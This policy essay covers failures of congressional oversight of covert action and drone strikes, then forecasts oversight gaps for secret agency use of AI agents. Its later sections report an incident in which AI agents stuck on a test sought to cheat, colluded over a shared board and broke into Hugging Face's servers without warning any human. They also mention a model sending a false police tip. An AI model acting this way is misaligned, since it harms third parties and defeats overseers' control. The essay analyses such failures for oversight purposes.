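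### The NSA's warrantless program

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders, and to collect records of Americans' communications in bulk. The law generally required the government to get approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for such wiretaps and to notify the congressional intelligence committees.

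The White House told a few congressional leaders instead. Officials first briefed the heads of the two intelligence committees on October 25. Members of Congress received 17 briefings before the program became public, according to a later count by the inspectors general of five agencies. Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten 2003 letter that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without help. He kept a sealed copy of it as proof that he had objected. Representative Jane Harman's 2006 complaint about restricted briefings, which DeVine quotes, was also about this program.

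In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that the whole program was legal. The White House called in congressional leaders and then renewed the program anyway. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed it should continue, but several of them denied this. Bush changed the program only after senior Justice Department officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign.

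The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. The article led to a public debate and a change in the law, which seventeen earlier briefings had not produced. The full committees began to receive briefings after the article appeared. In January 2007 the administration brought the wiretapping under the surveillance court, and in 2008 Congress wrote a revised form of it into law as Section 702.

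### The CIA's interrogation program

The CIA began holding suspected terrorists in secret prisons in 2002. That August, it waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times. It first described its interrogation methods to the leaders of the intelligence committees the following month. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, later said that the CIA had not told her it was already waterboarding anyone. But in its own summary of the briefing, the agency wrote that it described the techniques it had used. The CIA did not brief the other committee members on the methods until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

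By then newspapers had reported much of the program, and the CIA had destroyed some of the best evidence. The agency had videotaped the interrogation of two prisoners, and Harman had warned it in writing in 2003 not to destroy the tapes. The head of its clandestine service had all 92 tapes destroyed in November 2005, a week after The Washington Post reported on the secret prisons. The destruction became public only in 2007, and the Senate committee's inquiry into it grew into a study of the entire program.

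The committee published a summary of that study in December 2014, after its staff reviewed more than six million pages. It concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about how harsh the interrogations were and what they achieved. For example, CIA director Michael Hayden told the committee in 2007 that the agency had held fewer than 100 prisoners, but the committee's staff counted at least 119.

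The CIA conceded that it had managed the program badly at first and that some of its statements had been wrong. It denied trying to mislead anyone and said that prisoners who underwent the harsh methods had provided useful intelligence. The committee's Republicans also objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers, which a criminal investigation had made difficult. The lack of interviews weakens conclusions about what officials intended. It matters much less to the finding that briefings were inaccurate, because the staff could compare them with the agency's own cables.

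During the investigation, the committee's staff worked on a computer network that the CIA had set up for them. In early 2014 agency employees searched parts of it because they suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review they were not supposed to have. Director John Brennan publicly dismissed the committee's complaint. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's side of the network, and Brennan apologized. A board he appointed recommended against punishing the employees.

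President Obama ended the program in 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited interrogators in every agency to methods in the Army's manual.

### The program that Panetta ended

On June 23, 2009, four months after becoming CIA director, Leon Panetta learned of a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. The agency had worked on it intermittently since 2001 without telling the congressional intelligence committees. Panetta canceled it and informed both committees the next day. The New York Times then reported that Vice President Cheney had told the CIA to keep it from Congress.

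Former officials replied that the plan to create killing teams had never produced an operation, so there had been nothing to report. But the law required notice of "significant anticipated" activities, and an eight-year effort seems to qualify. In 2010 Congress tightened the rules on limited notice, partly by requiring presidents to give written reasons for it.

### How the cases came to light

The table lists 11 cases in which Congress, or most of the members who should have known, heard late, incompletely or not at all.

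| Case | What Congress heard at the time | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination plots, 1960s | No known notice | A leaked presidential remark, then a Senate investigation |
| Chile, 1970 | Nothing, then denials | Closed testimony that a congressman leaked, then a Senate investigation |
| Angola, 1975 | Incomplete notice | Formal notice, then a senator's trip and press reports |
| Iran rescue operations, 1980 | Nothing until they were over | Formal notice afterwards |
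| Harbor mining, 1984 | Passing mentions | A newspaper |
| Contra supplies, 1984–86 | Denials | A plane that Nicaragua shot down, then Justice Department officials |
| Arms for Iran, 1985–86 | Nothing | A magazine |
| Guatemala, 1991–95 | Nothing | A complaint from a missing man's wife |
| NSA wiretapping, 2001–05 | Briefings for a few leaders | A newspaper |
| CIA interrogation, 2002–06 | Briefings mainly for committee leaders | Newspapers, then a Senate investigation |
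| Killing teams, 2001–09 | Nothing | Formal notice by a new director |

Formal notice revealed three of the 11 cases, including Angola, though there it revealed only part of the story. The other eight surfaced through leaks, the press, outsiders, an accident or an investigation. Investigations mostly came later, and Congress was good at finding out what had happened once somebody else had given it a reason to look.

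### The case for the defense

These cases are not a fair sample of covert action. If the president tells the committees about an operation in time, they approve it, and it works, the public will probably never hear of it. The same is true if they object and the president quietly drops it. The count also overstates the importance of leaks, since a problem that an agency reports in secret is much less likely to become public than one a newspaper reports.

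In some known cases, the committees changed or stopped operations. In 1988 Reagan signed a finding to remove Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, by force if necessary. The Senate committee feared that Noriega might be killed and voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw it. The administration promised to warn Noriega if it learned that its partners planned to assassinate him, and gave his opponents more nonlethal aid. When a coup against Noriega failed the next year, the national security adviser partly blamed the committee's restrictions, though its chairman said it had given the administration everything it asked for.

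After the Iran affair, the Senate committee began reviewing every covert action each quarter, and both committees refused money for some of them. Snider concludes that most administrations back off when the committees remain firmly opposed, but adds that this has not happened often. The committees could also check operations on the ground. In 1984, a Senate committee staff member went to Pakistan, over strenuous objections from CIA officers, to find out whether American-funded weapons were reaching the Afghan resistance.

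Presidents also have some reason to worry about leaks from Congress. Colby's closed testimony on Angola appeared in The New York Times the next day. In 1995 House Speaker Newt Gingrich put $18 million for a covert program against Iran into a classified budget, and the press reported it before the president signed the bill.

These cases are better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often, because the selection problem makes the failure rate impossible to calculate from them. Oversight didn't necessarily work better in the hidden cases, since operations that an agency successfully conceals from Congress also stay out of the record.

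### Six recurring failures

1. **Choice of label.** Officials put an activity in a category, or give it to an organization, with weaker reporting rules. In 1994 an American ambassador told Croatia that he had "no instructions" about Iranian arms passing through to Bosnia, and the shipments grew. The House committee called this traditional diplomacy, which needs no finding. The Senate committee rejected that label but could not agree on whether it was covert action.
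2. **Narrow notice.** A few leaders hear about a program but have no staff, notes or colleagues to help them judge it, as with the NSA's wiretapping.
3. **Late notice.** The committees hear after the decision has become hard to reverse. The CIA had already used its harshest interrogation methods before it described them to anyone in Congress.
4. **Misleading briefings.** Officials say something false, as Helms did about Chile, or mention the important fact so briefly that members miss it, as Casey did with the mining.
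5. **Growth beyond the original approval.** The program in Nicaragua began as an effort to stop arms shipments and came to include mining harbors.
6. **Lost records.** Officials destroy the evidence or never create it. Poindexter destroyed a finding and the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, while many early briefings left no written trace.

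## What happened when the CIA and the military ran the same weapon?

Since 2001 the CIA and the military have both killed people with armed drones, often with the same kind of aircraft and sometimes in the same country. Drones are therefore the closest thing to a test of what changes when a different institution uses the same weapon. The test is rough because the two mostly operated in different countries and the government has never published separate casualty figures for them.

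The military could talk about its strikes, and outsiders could investigate its mistakes more easily than the CIA's. But congressional staff watched the CIA's strikes more closely, and some military strikes were nearly as secret as the CIA's.

### How two drone programs grew up side by side

Soon after the attacks of September 11, President Bush signed a finding that gave the CIA wide authority to capture and kill al-Qaeda members. The agency used drones in Afghanistan, then in Yemen, and in 2004 began strikes in Pakistan that increased sharply from about 2008, according to PBS. The military had its own drones in Iraq and Afghanistan. Outside those wars, Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) carried out most of the military's strikes. The Pentagon created JSOC as the headquarters for its most secret units after the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980. Eventually the CIA and JSOC were both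 hunting the same branch of al-Qaeda in Yemen.

The CIA, rather than the military, carried out drone strikes in Pakistan mainly for diplomatic reasons. After 2001 Pakistan agreed to allow CIA drone strikes on its territory but not American military operations, because both governments could deny what the CIA did (Dilanian, 2015, *New push to give Pentagon the lead on drone strikes*). Many of the CIA's drone pilots were Air Force personnel on loan to the agency. A pilot could therefore do much the same job for either organization, but the rules on who would be told about it were different.

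### Approval, notice, investigation and redress

One presidential finding covered the CIA's whole campaign, so the president did not have to sign a new one for each strike. The New York Times reported in 2012 that President Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia, but only the riskier ones in Pakistan. The CIA could approve the rest itself. In May 2013 Obama issued rules for strikes outside war zones that, on paper, held the CIA and the military to the same standard. In a speech quoted by Government Executive (2014), he said there had to be "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured".

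The CIA reported its strikes to the intelligence committees, and the military reported to the defense committees. Congressional aides told Dilanian that intelligence committee staff watched video of every CIA strike, but that Armed Services committee staff did not watch video of every military strike. So the CIA seems to have shown its overseers more than the military did, even though it could say almost nothing to the public.

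Both organizations reviewed their strikes. The military has sometimes published the results, at least in summary, but the CIA has not. In March 2011, a CIA strike hit a meeting of tribal elders at Datta Khel in Pakistan and killed about 40 people. Pakistan's army chief condemned the strike, and independent investigators concluded that most of the dead were civilians. American officials, speaking anonymously, insisted that the dead were militants, and the US government has never published an account of the strike.

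The Defense Department can make voluntary condolence payments to survivors and families, and Congress has set aside up to $3 million a year for these payments. The CIA has no public system for redress. Families of people it killed would first have to persuade the government to admit that the agency was responsible.

| | CIA | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Public acknowledgment | Rare, apart from anonymous remarks to reporters | Common in open wars, less so for JSOC strikes elsewhere |
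| Approval | A finding for the campaign; the president or the CIA for a given strike | The president or Secretary of Defense for the campaign; the president or a commander for a given strike |
| Congress | Intelligence committees, whose staff watched every strike on video | Defense committees, whose staff did not |
| Investigation of deaths | Secret | Sometimes public, in whole or part |
| Redress | No public system | Voluntary payments |

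JSOC's December 2013 strike on a convoy in Yemen only partly fits the pattern of military strikes. It killed a dozen people in what tribal leaders said was a wedding procession, and the Pentagon published no investigation. The Washington Post later reported that the families had received more than $1 million, formally from Yemen's government, though it was unclear whether the United States had supplied the money.

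### The transfer that Congress blocked

Obama announced in 2013 that he wanted the armed forces to take over killing militants abroad, partly for transparency, since the military could discuss its operations. Other supporters of the change wanted the CIA to go back to spying, which they thought it had neglected.

Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, opposed the move. She said the committee had watched the CIA "exercise patience and discretion" and that the military program had not done this nearly as well, according to Defense News' *McCain, Feinstein Split Over Shifting Strike UAV Program to Military*. She later told Dilanian that the difference arose because military personnel rotated through short tours, while the CIA's people stayed and might gather intelligence on one target for months.

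Feinstein was willing to criticize the CIA, and had led the study that accused it of misleading Congress about interrogation. But her committee saw the CIA's strikes in much more detail than the military's, which made a fair comparison difficult, and its members stood to lose oversight of a high-profile program. The Government Affairs Institute's *Fight Club* describes the wider dispute as partly about budgets and jurisdiction. The convoy strike in Yemen seemed to support her view, but a later CIA strike that killed two hostages did not.

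In January 2014 Congress blocked the transfer with a provision in the classified annex to a spending bill. When Senator John McCain, a member of the Armed Services Committee, objected on the Senate floor, he had to cite a newspaper report of the provision (Congressional Record, 2014). Lawfare's *Congressional Control of Intelligence Programs (sometimes)* says that his committee, which would have gained oversight of the strikes, had apparently not known about the provision, though Feinstein, who also sat on the Appropriations Committee, presumably had. Secrecy within Congress thus helped determine which committee would oversee the strikes.

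The provision slowed the plan but didn't end it. By 2015 officials wanted the CIA to find targets and the military to fire. They still had to connect incompatible computer systems, and the CIA did not want to reveal its most sensitive sources to commanders who would reasonably ask why they were attacking someone. By the end of Obama's term, the military was carrying out more of the strikes. In 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had given the CIA new authority to conduct strikes.

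### How many civilians died?

The government first published totals in July 2016, covering strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) reported that 473 strikes had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. It also acknowledged that independent organizations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for those years ranged from just over 200 to slightly more than 900.

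Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, averaged three monitoring groups' figures to get 474 civilian deaths in about 578 strikes. This is not directly comparable with the official total, because it includes the first half of 2016 and 50 strikes under Bush. But the government's own comparison shows that the gap remains even for identical years.

To explain the gap, officials said they had intelligence that outsiders lacked, such as intercepted messages and video from before and after a strike, and that terrorist groups planted false reports in local media. Officials denied counting every man of military age near a target as a combatant, and said the non-combatant range included people whose status they could not establish. These are sensible reasons to expect some difference, but nobody outside the government could check them because the summary gave no figures by strike,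 year, country or agency. If 30 of the people killed at Datta Khel were civilians, that one strike would account for between a quarter and almost half of the official total, but the summary does not show how the government counted them.

Obama had also ordered the intelligence director to publish such figures every year. The next summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), covered 53 strikes. This time the government said it had found no discrepancies with credible independent reports. Just Security pointed out that this was a sharp change from the previous summary.

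It was the last summary published under the order. The Trump administration did not publish the one due in 2018, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement, which the White House called "superfluous". By then Congress had required the Defense Department by law to report every year on civilian casualties from its own operations, but that law does not cover the CIA. After 2019, therefore, if a strike was transferred from the military to the CIA, any civilian casualties were no longer part of the required public count.

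### Two mistakes the government admitted

In January 2015 a drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The operators had not known the hostages were there. Obama announced the deaths three months later, took responsibility and apologized. But he could describe the strike only as an American counterterrorism operation, because the CIA's strikes in Pakistan were still officially secret even though, as Dilanian notes, the whole world knew about them. The Italian press later reported that the United States had paid Lo Porto's family more than €1 million.

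The military made its best-known admission in 2021. On August 29, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a military drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had mistaken him for a bomber. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous". On September 10, a New York Times investigation based partly on security camera footage showed that Ahmadi had probably been loading water containers. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week later.

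An Air Force inspector general then reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of law. The Pentagon offered the family payments and help to relocate, but punished nobody. The Times later sued and obtained video of the strike and part of a military investigation.

The public learned far more about the Kabul strike. People could name the responsible command, read some of the reasoning and watch the footage. The difference is partly due to which institution ran the strike and partly due to location, because reporters could reach a house in Kabul within hours but could hardly ever reach a compound in Pakistan's tribal areas. Neither admission was routine. The government owed two Western families an explanation for the Pakistan strike, and a newspaper had disproved its account of the Kabul strike, but most families who lost someone to a drone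 had neither advantage.

The Kabul strike also led to reform. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and set up a center to support it. In 2025, under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the center.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration says carry drugs. These attacks are a good test of whether military operations are open, because officials announce them on social media, usually with short edited videos.

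A government can announce a strike without explaining it. Judge Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. President Trump authorized force against designated criminal groups on July 25, 2025. On August 5, Hegseth issued an "execute order" for strikes on boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The first strike came on September 2, and the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion three days later. Government lawyers may have agreed on the legal argument earlier. A Pentagon lawyer told senators that a group from the CIA, the White House and several departments had worked on it.

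Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) ran the first strike on a boat, which killed 11 people. Turse (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* that the aircraft looked like a civilian plane and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. The first attack left two survivors clinging to the wreck, and the military killed them in a second attack. Before the second attack, the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, asked JSOC's top lawyer for advice, Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*. Turse also reports that a senior officer later told a closed briefing that some of the 11 may have been victims of human trafficking.

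Congress obtained the legal opinion slowly. Most of the dates below come from Stein, Kaufman and colleagues' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is the account that lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave when suing to obtain the opinion.

| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | The public | That a strike had taken place, with edited video |
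| October 7 | Senate Armed Services Committee | That the opinion existed; a Pentagon lawyer said he had no discretion to share it |
| October 29 | A group of senators | The opinion itself |
| November 4–5 | The senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, then 12 members from both parties | He read the opinion; officials cited it when briefing the 12 |
| By December 1 | All members of Congress and the lawyers of the relevant committees | The opinion, according to the White House |
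| By August 2026 | Senate Armed Services Committee | The execute order, the secret list of groups and information about targets |

Although the military was the operator, members of both the defense and intelligence committees read the legal opinion at around the same time, about two months after the first strike. The administration's willingness to share it seems to have mattered more than which committees had jurisdiction. Senator Warner complained that Democrats had been left out of the October 29 briefing. Congress also had to press for the footage. A draft of that year's defense act would have cut Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over the unedited videos, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for ‘immediate’ release of legal opinion*. Staff who oversaw the CIA's drones had routinely watched such videos.

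The defense committees eventually received enough information to judge the campaign. Senator Tim Kaine compared the targeting criteria with the information on targets and concluded that the military had killed people who did not meet the criteria, according to ABC News' *Kaine says US boat strikes likely killed people 'not involved in narcotrafficking'* (2026). Secretary Hegseth maintains that the strikes are lawful. Kaine could not publish the evidence because the list of groups is classified, so the public has to decide whom to believe without seeing what either man relies on.

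The ACLU's lawsuit has not yet forced the release of the opinion. On September 30, 2026, the court found that the Defense Department treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy", which defeated two of the government's grounds for secrecy, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). A third ground protects advice to the president, but the government can lose that protection by circulating the advice too widely. Engelmayer therefore ordered the government to tell him who had read the opinion. He remarked that a commander's "need to know" the limits of his authority did not make him a presidential adviser, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). This gives the government an odd incentive to limit how many of the officers who carry out the strikes read the law they are supposed to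 follow. The government also argues that the opinion is classified and that an intelligence statute protects it, but the September decision concentrated on the other grounds. The government was still filing papers on November 18, and the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists no release.

Public acknowledgment did allow some scrutiny. News organizations could count the dead, which the ACLU put at 234 by the end of September 2026. An inspector general reported that the campaign had cost more than $820 million, and relatives of two men killed in one strike sued for wrongful death. None of this has stopped the attacks. In October 2025, the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to end them. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that another strike killed six people on November 30,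 2026. A retired Coast Guard admiral argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (Bert, 2026) that lawmakers could still end the campaign through the annual defense act.

The CIA took part in the same confrontation with Venezuela. In December 2025 CNN reported that the agency had used a drone to strike a dock on the Venezuelan coast. Trump had already hinted at the attack in a radio interview. A president can evidently choose to reveal a CIA strike and to withhold the legal basis for a military one.

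### What carries over to AI

Outsiders could challenge the official account of drone strikes because the strikes left physical evidence. Reporters in Kabul had a burned car, neighbors to interview and camera footage. Monitoring groups used local news and sometimes visited the sites. AI agents that alter a foreign ministry's purchase records leave less evidence, such as a stalled order that perhaps no clerk can explain. The ministry may never discover the intrusion, or may keep quiet about it out of embarrassment. The fullest record would be the agents' own log, which the intelligence agency controls, so it would be almost impossible for outsiders to count errors as Zenko did.

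Investigators can learn from the wreckage who died in a strike, but not how a model helped choose the target. Investigators of the Kabul strike could ask analysts why they had mistaken water containers for explosives. If software had flagged the car, investigators would have needed the data it received and the exact version of the software that processed it. The military could also have admitted the mistake without mentioning the software.

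The CIA's practice of showing every strike to committee staff would be hard to repeat with AI agents. The 473 strikes in the official count come to roughly 68 a year, or fewer than two a week, and a small staff can watch that much video. AI agents working in foreign networks could take thousands of steps a day. Staff would have to rely on samples or summaries, which the agency would probably prepare.

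The political lessons apply more easily to AI. Members of Congress defended the program that their own committee supervised. The reporting requirement created by presidential order lasted less than three years, while the one set by statute survived the change of president. Any reporting rules under NSPM-11 would be as easy to revoke as that order.

An AI operation would also be much easier to move between institutions than the drones were. The drone transfer needed money, compatible systems and Pakistan's consent, and it took so long that reporters learned of it and senators argued about it in public. NSPM-11 directs agencies to share their models, and the NSA and Cyber Command already share a commander. If an operation passed from one to the other, Congress might have no budget line to block, and the press might have no dispute to report.

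## Which gaps should be expected when agencies use AI in secret?

Oversight of covert action has failed in six recurring ways. Two will probably get worse as agencies use AI agents: programs will grow beyond what anyone approved, and Congress will learn of them too late to influence them. Officials will also give more inaccurate briefings, often without knowing it. Lost records might become rarer, since software can log what it does. The evidence for this forecast is indirect, because the public knows so little about the agencies' use of frontier AI that it would be unlikely to notice a failure.

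### The double black box

Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box" in which secrecy is the outer box and the AI model is the inner one. People outside the government can't see what a secret agency does, and even those inside often can't tell why a model produced a given answer. In an essay for Just Security, Deeks argues that AI makes it harder for overseers to establish whether a secret decision was lawful, whether it was sensible, who was at fault if it went wrong, and how officials justify it.

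The outer box also hides information from officials. In a 2025 interview with Lawfare, Deeks pointed out that a Justice Department lawyer with access to nuclear secrets may know nothing about a counterterrorism operation. A government lawyer or inspector general with a high clearance may therefore see neither the operation nor the model.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center accepts most of this diagnosis but doubts that existing reporting rules would fit AI. Patel notes that the rules for covert action and risky cyber operations "presume a discrete set of identifiable actions". An AI system that supports commanders may run day and night, so Congress would first have to decide which of its outputs or mistakes require a notice. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information if they got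 it. Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about a model's training data and error rates, but Patel is not sure it would unless Congress required the government to disclose them.

Patel offers one encouraging precedent, Congress's requirement that the government review important surveillance court opinions for release. The public learned a good deal from the published versions about programs that had been secret for years. Patel suggested doing something similar with the lists of high-impact AI uses that the Biden memorandum required agencies to compile. NSPM-11 dropped that requirement, so agencies may no longer have such lists to publish.

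### Agents can outgrow an approval within days

The CIA's program in Nicaragua took more than two years to grow from stopping arms shipments to mining harbors. Such an operation needs boats, explosives and money, and each request for them gives someone a chance to object. AI agents that already have access to a network can change what they are doing without making a request that someone could object to.

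In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got stuck on a test, looked for ways to cheat, and ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a stuck agent left a request for help on July 8 where other agents could read it. On July 11 agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had something close to administrator access to several groups of those servers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". When another paused before running unauthorized code, a third posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

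Approvals written for single operations can't keep up with this. Officials could require AI agents to stop and ask before each new kind of action, but that would sacrifice much of the speed that made the agents attractive. It is easier to approve a broad goal and a long list of permitted methods. The agents would then rarely exceed their approval, because it would cover nearly anything. Congress might receive an accurate, timely notice that described only the goal.

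Notice may come even later because the operator may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on the victim's servers. If the military's 48-hour rule had applied to the company, and the deadline had run from the break-in, it would have passed a week before OpenAI made that connection.

We can be fairly confident in both forecasts because neither depends on an official acting in bad faith. An agency could still avoid much of the problem by giving its AI agents tools that can't do anything beyond the task. OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards for its tests, whereas an agency would have good reasons to keep its own on.

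### New labels

AI should also make it somewhat easier for officials to choose a label with weaker reporting rules, since the same AI agents can do different jobs for different agencies. But the law already gave officials plenty of discretion, so AI's effect is probably modest.

AI does give agencies some new labels for their activities. The NSA reportedly had permission to use Mythos "experimentally", and an agency might sincerely regard a test on a live foreign network as research that needs no separate notice. It could also describe a system that picks surveillance targets as an analysis tool, or an unplanned attack as a malfunction. Patel's point about discrete actions applies here too. If officials treat a continuously running system as equipment, they may report its purchase but never what it does.

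### Briefings that are wrong in good faith

Richard Helms told senators that the CIA had not passed money to Salvador Allende's opponents, though he knew it had. An official who briefs Congress about an AI system may give an equally false account without realizing it.

If senators asked why an AI agent chose to attack one network over another, an official could prompt the model for an explanation and pass it on. Deeks warned that such explanations "may just simply be made up" even if they make intuitive sense. Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, replied that people also invent reasons for what they did, sometimes without realizing it. Deeks agreed, but noted that Congress can call a cabinet secretary back and keep asking questions to test whether the answers are consistent.

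A model should be easier to question than a person in one respect. Investigators can rerun it on the same inputs, change one detail and see whether its choice changes, but only if they have access to the same model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from querying the model.

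Officials can also overstate how carefully people check a model's work. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that "time constraints, protocols, or disinterest" keep people from verifying what AI systems conclude. He was warning about rubber-stamping in general, but the warning fits intelligence work well. An agency could truthfully tell Congress that an analyst approves every target, even if each analyst has ten seconds per target and almost never disagrees with the software.

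The government has made false statements to the surveillance court about the NSA's phone-records software, and more mistakes of this kind seem likely as agencies adopt AI. Deliberate lies might become less common if committee staff can compare briefings with the AI system's logs.

### Fewer people who could object

Secret programs have often come to light because somebody inside them objected. Deputy director John McMahon insisted on a finding after the CIA helped fly missiles to Iran, and Justice Department officials prepared to resign over the NSA's warrantless program. Newspapers that exposed other programs generally needed sources who knew about them, and AI could reduce the number of people who know.

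A rough calculation shows how much a smaller staff might reduce the chance that someone reports a serious abuse. Suppose each person on a program has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is about 33 percent with 40 people and about 4 percent with four. Real colleagues influence each other, and the few who remain might be unusually loyal or unusually worried. Still, a small team has fewer members who might disagree, and the agency can more easily work out which of them talked.

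AI agents seem a poor replacement for human objectors so far. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face attack. Of 533 agents that were active on the shared message board when the attack took off, more than 90 percent soon joined in. They often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent refused and called the others' conduct malicious, according to a copy of the investigation posted on LessWrong. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website that draws on the investigators' data, reports that three agents considered warning a human but that no agent is known to have tried.

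Developers could train AI agents to report abuses, but the intelligence agency using them would decide who receives the reports. If an AI agent refused an order, the agency could replace it with another copy or model. A human officer who refuses is harder to replace and may remember the order for decades.

The forecast about insiders is less certain than the ones about speed. Agencies may add AI to existing teams without shrinking them, and Ratcliffe has promised only that people will stay in charge. AI also adds potential witnesses, such as engineers at the companies that supply the models. Deeks mentions corporate whistleblowers as a possible check.

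Oversight has also failed before when agencies notified only a handful of congressional leaders. Officials may well argue that a model's capabilities are themselves a secret that few should know, but they have made similar arguments about other technology, so it's hard to say whether restricted briefings will become more frequent. They will almost certainly become less useful. Senator Rockefeller could not judge the NSA's wiretapping on his own, and a senator given a description of a thousand cooperating AI agents would find them even harder to judge.

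### Who answers for a mistake?

If an agency's AI agents crash a foreign bank's payment system when they were supposed to copy its records, nobody can discipline the model, and everyone involved might have a true defense. The operator can say that they followed instructions, the commander that the plan they approved relied on favorable test results, and the company that built the model that the agency customized it.

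No person told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's account of the incident shows how many causes there can be. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. The agents shared a software server that was not built to keep them apart. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was.

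NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads responsible, and a strict agency could discipline whoever approved the operation. But Patel notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't explain how to decide who is accountable if such a weapon causes unlawful harm.

Even before AI, officials seldom faced serious consequences for secret operations. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike, which resulted from ordinary human mistakes. Officials will therefore probably face weak consequences after an AI mistake too, but it is much less certain that AI will be the reason. AI mainly gives investigators another reason to conclude that a process failed rather than a particular person.

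### Would a similar incident inside an agency become known?

The public first learned of the Hugging Face attack from its victim. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's servers, but the company didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

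OpenAI then let outside researchers examine what had happened. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, agreed on the questions with them and could redact their report. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions about the draft. A commenter on LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

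Even so, the public learned a great deal within six weeks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Journalists can report such omissions only if they know the incident happened. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats now plan to investigate AI companies after these hacks.

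At an intelligence agency, the first step would often be missing, because a hacked foreign ministry may keep quiet. If it complained publicly, the White House could decline to comment, and nobody outside would know whether the AI agents had followed orders. The agency might notice the problem itself, perhaps sooner than OpenAI did. But detection can be slow even when the model's operator has nothing to hide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

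An agency that did notice the failure would have to tell the intelligence committees only if it judged the failure significant. An inspector general could then investigate with better access than METR had, because inspectors general have a legal right to records and don't need an invitation. So a serious incident would probably become known within the agency, and the committees might well hear about it. The public probably wouldn't, unless the agents strayed far enough to hit an American company or an ally, and security staff there found them and published what they found, as Hugging Face did.

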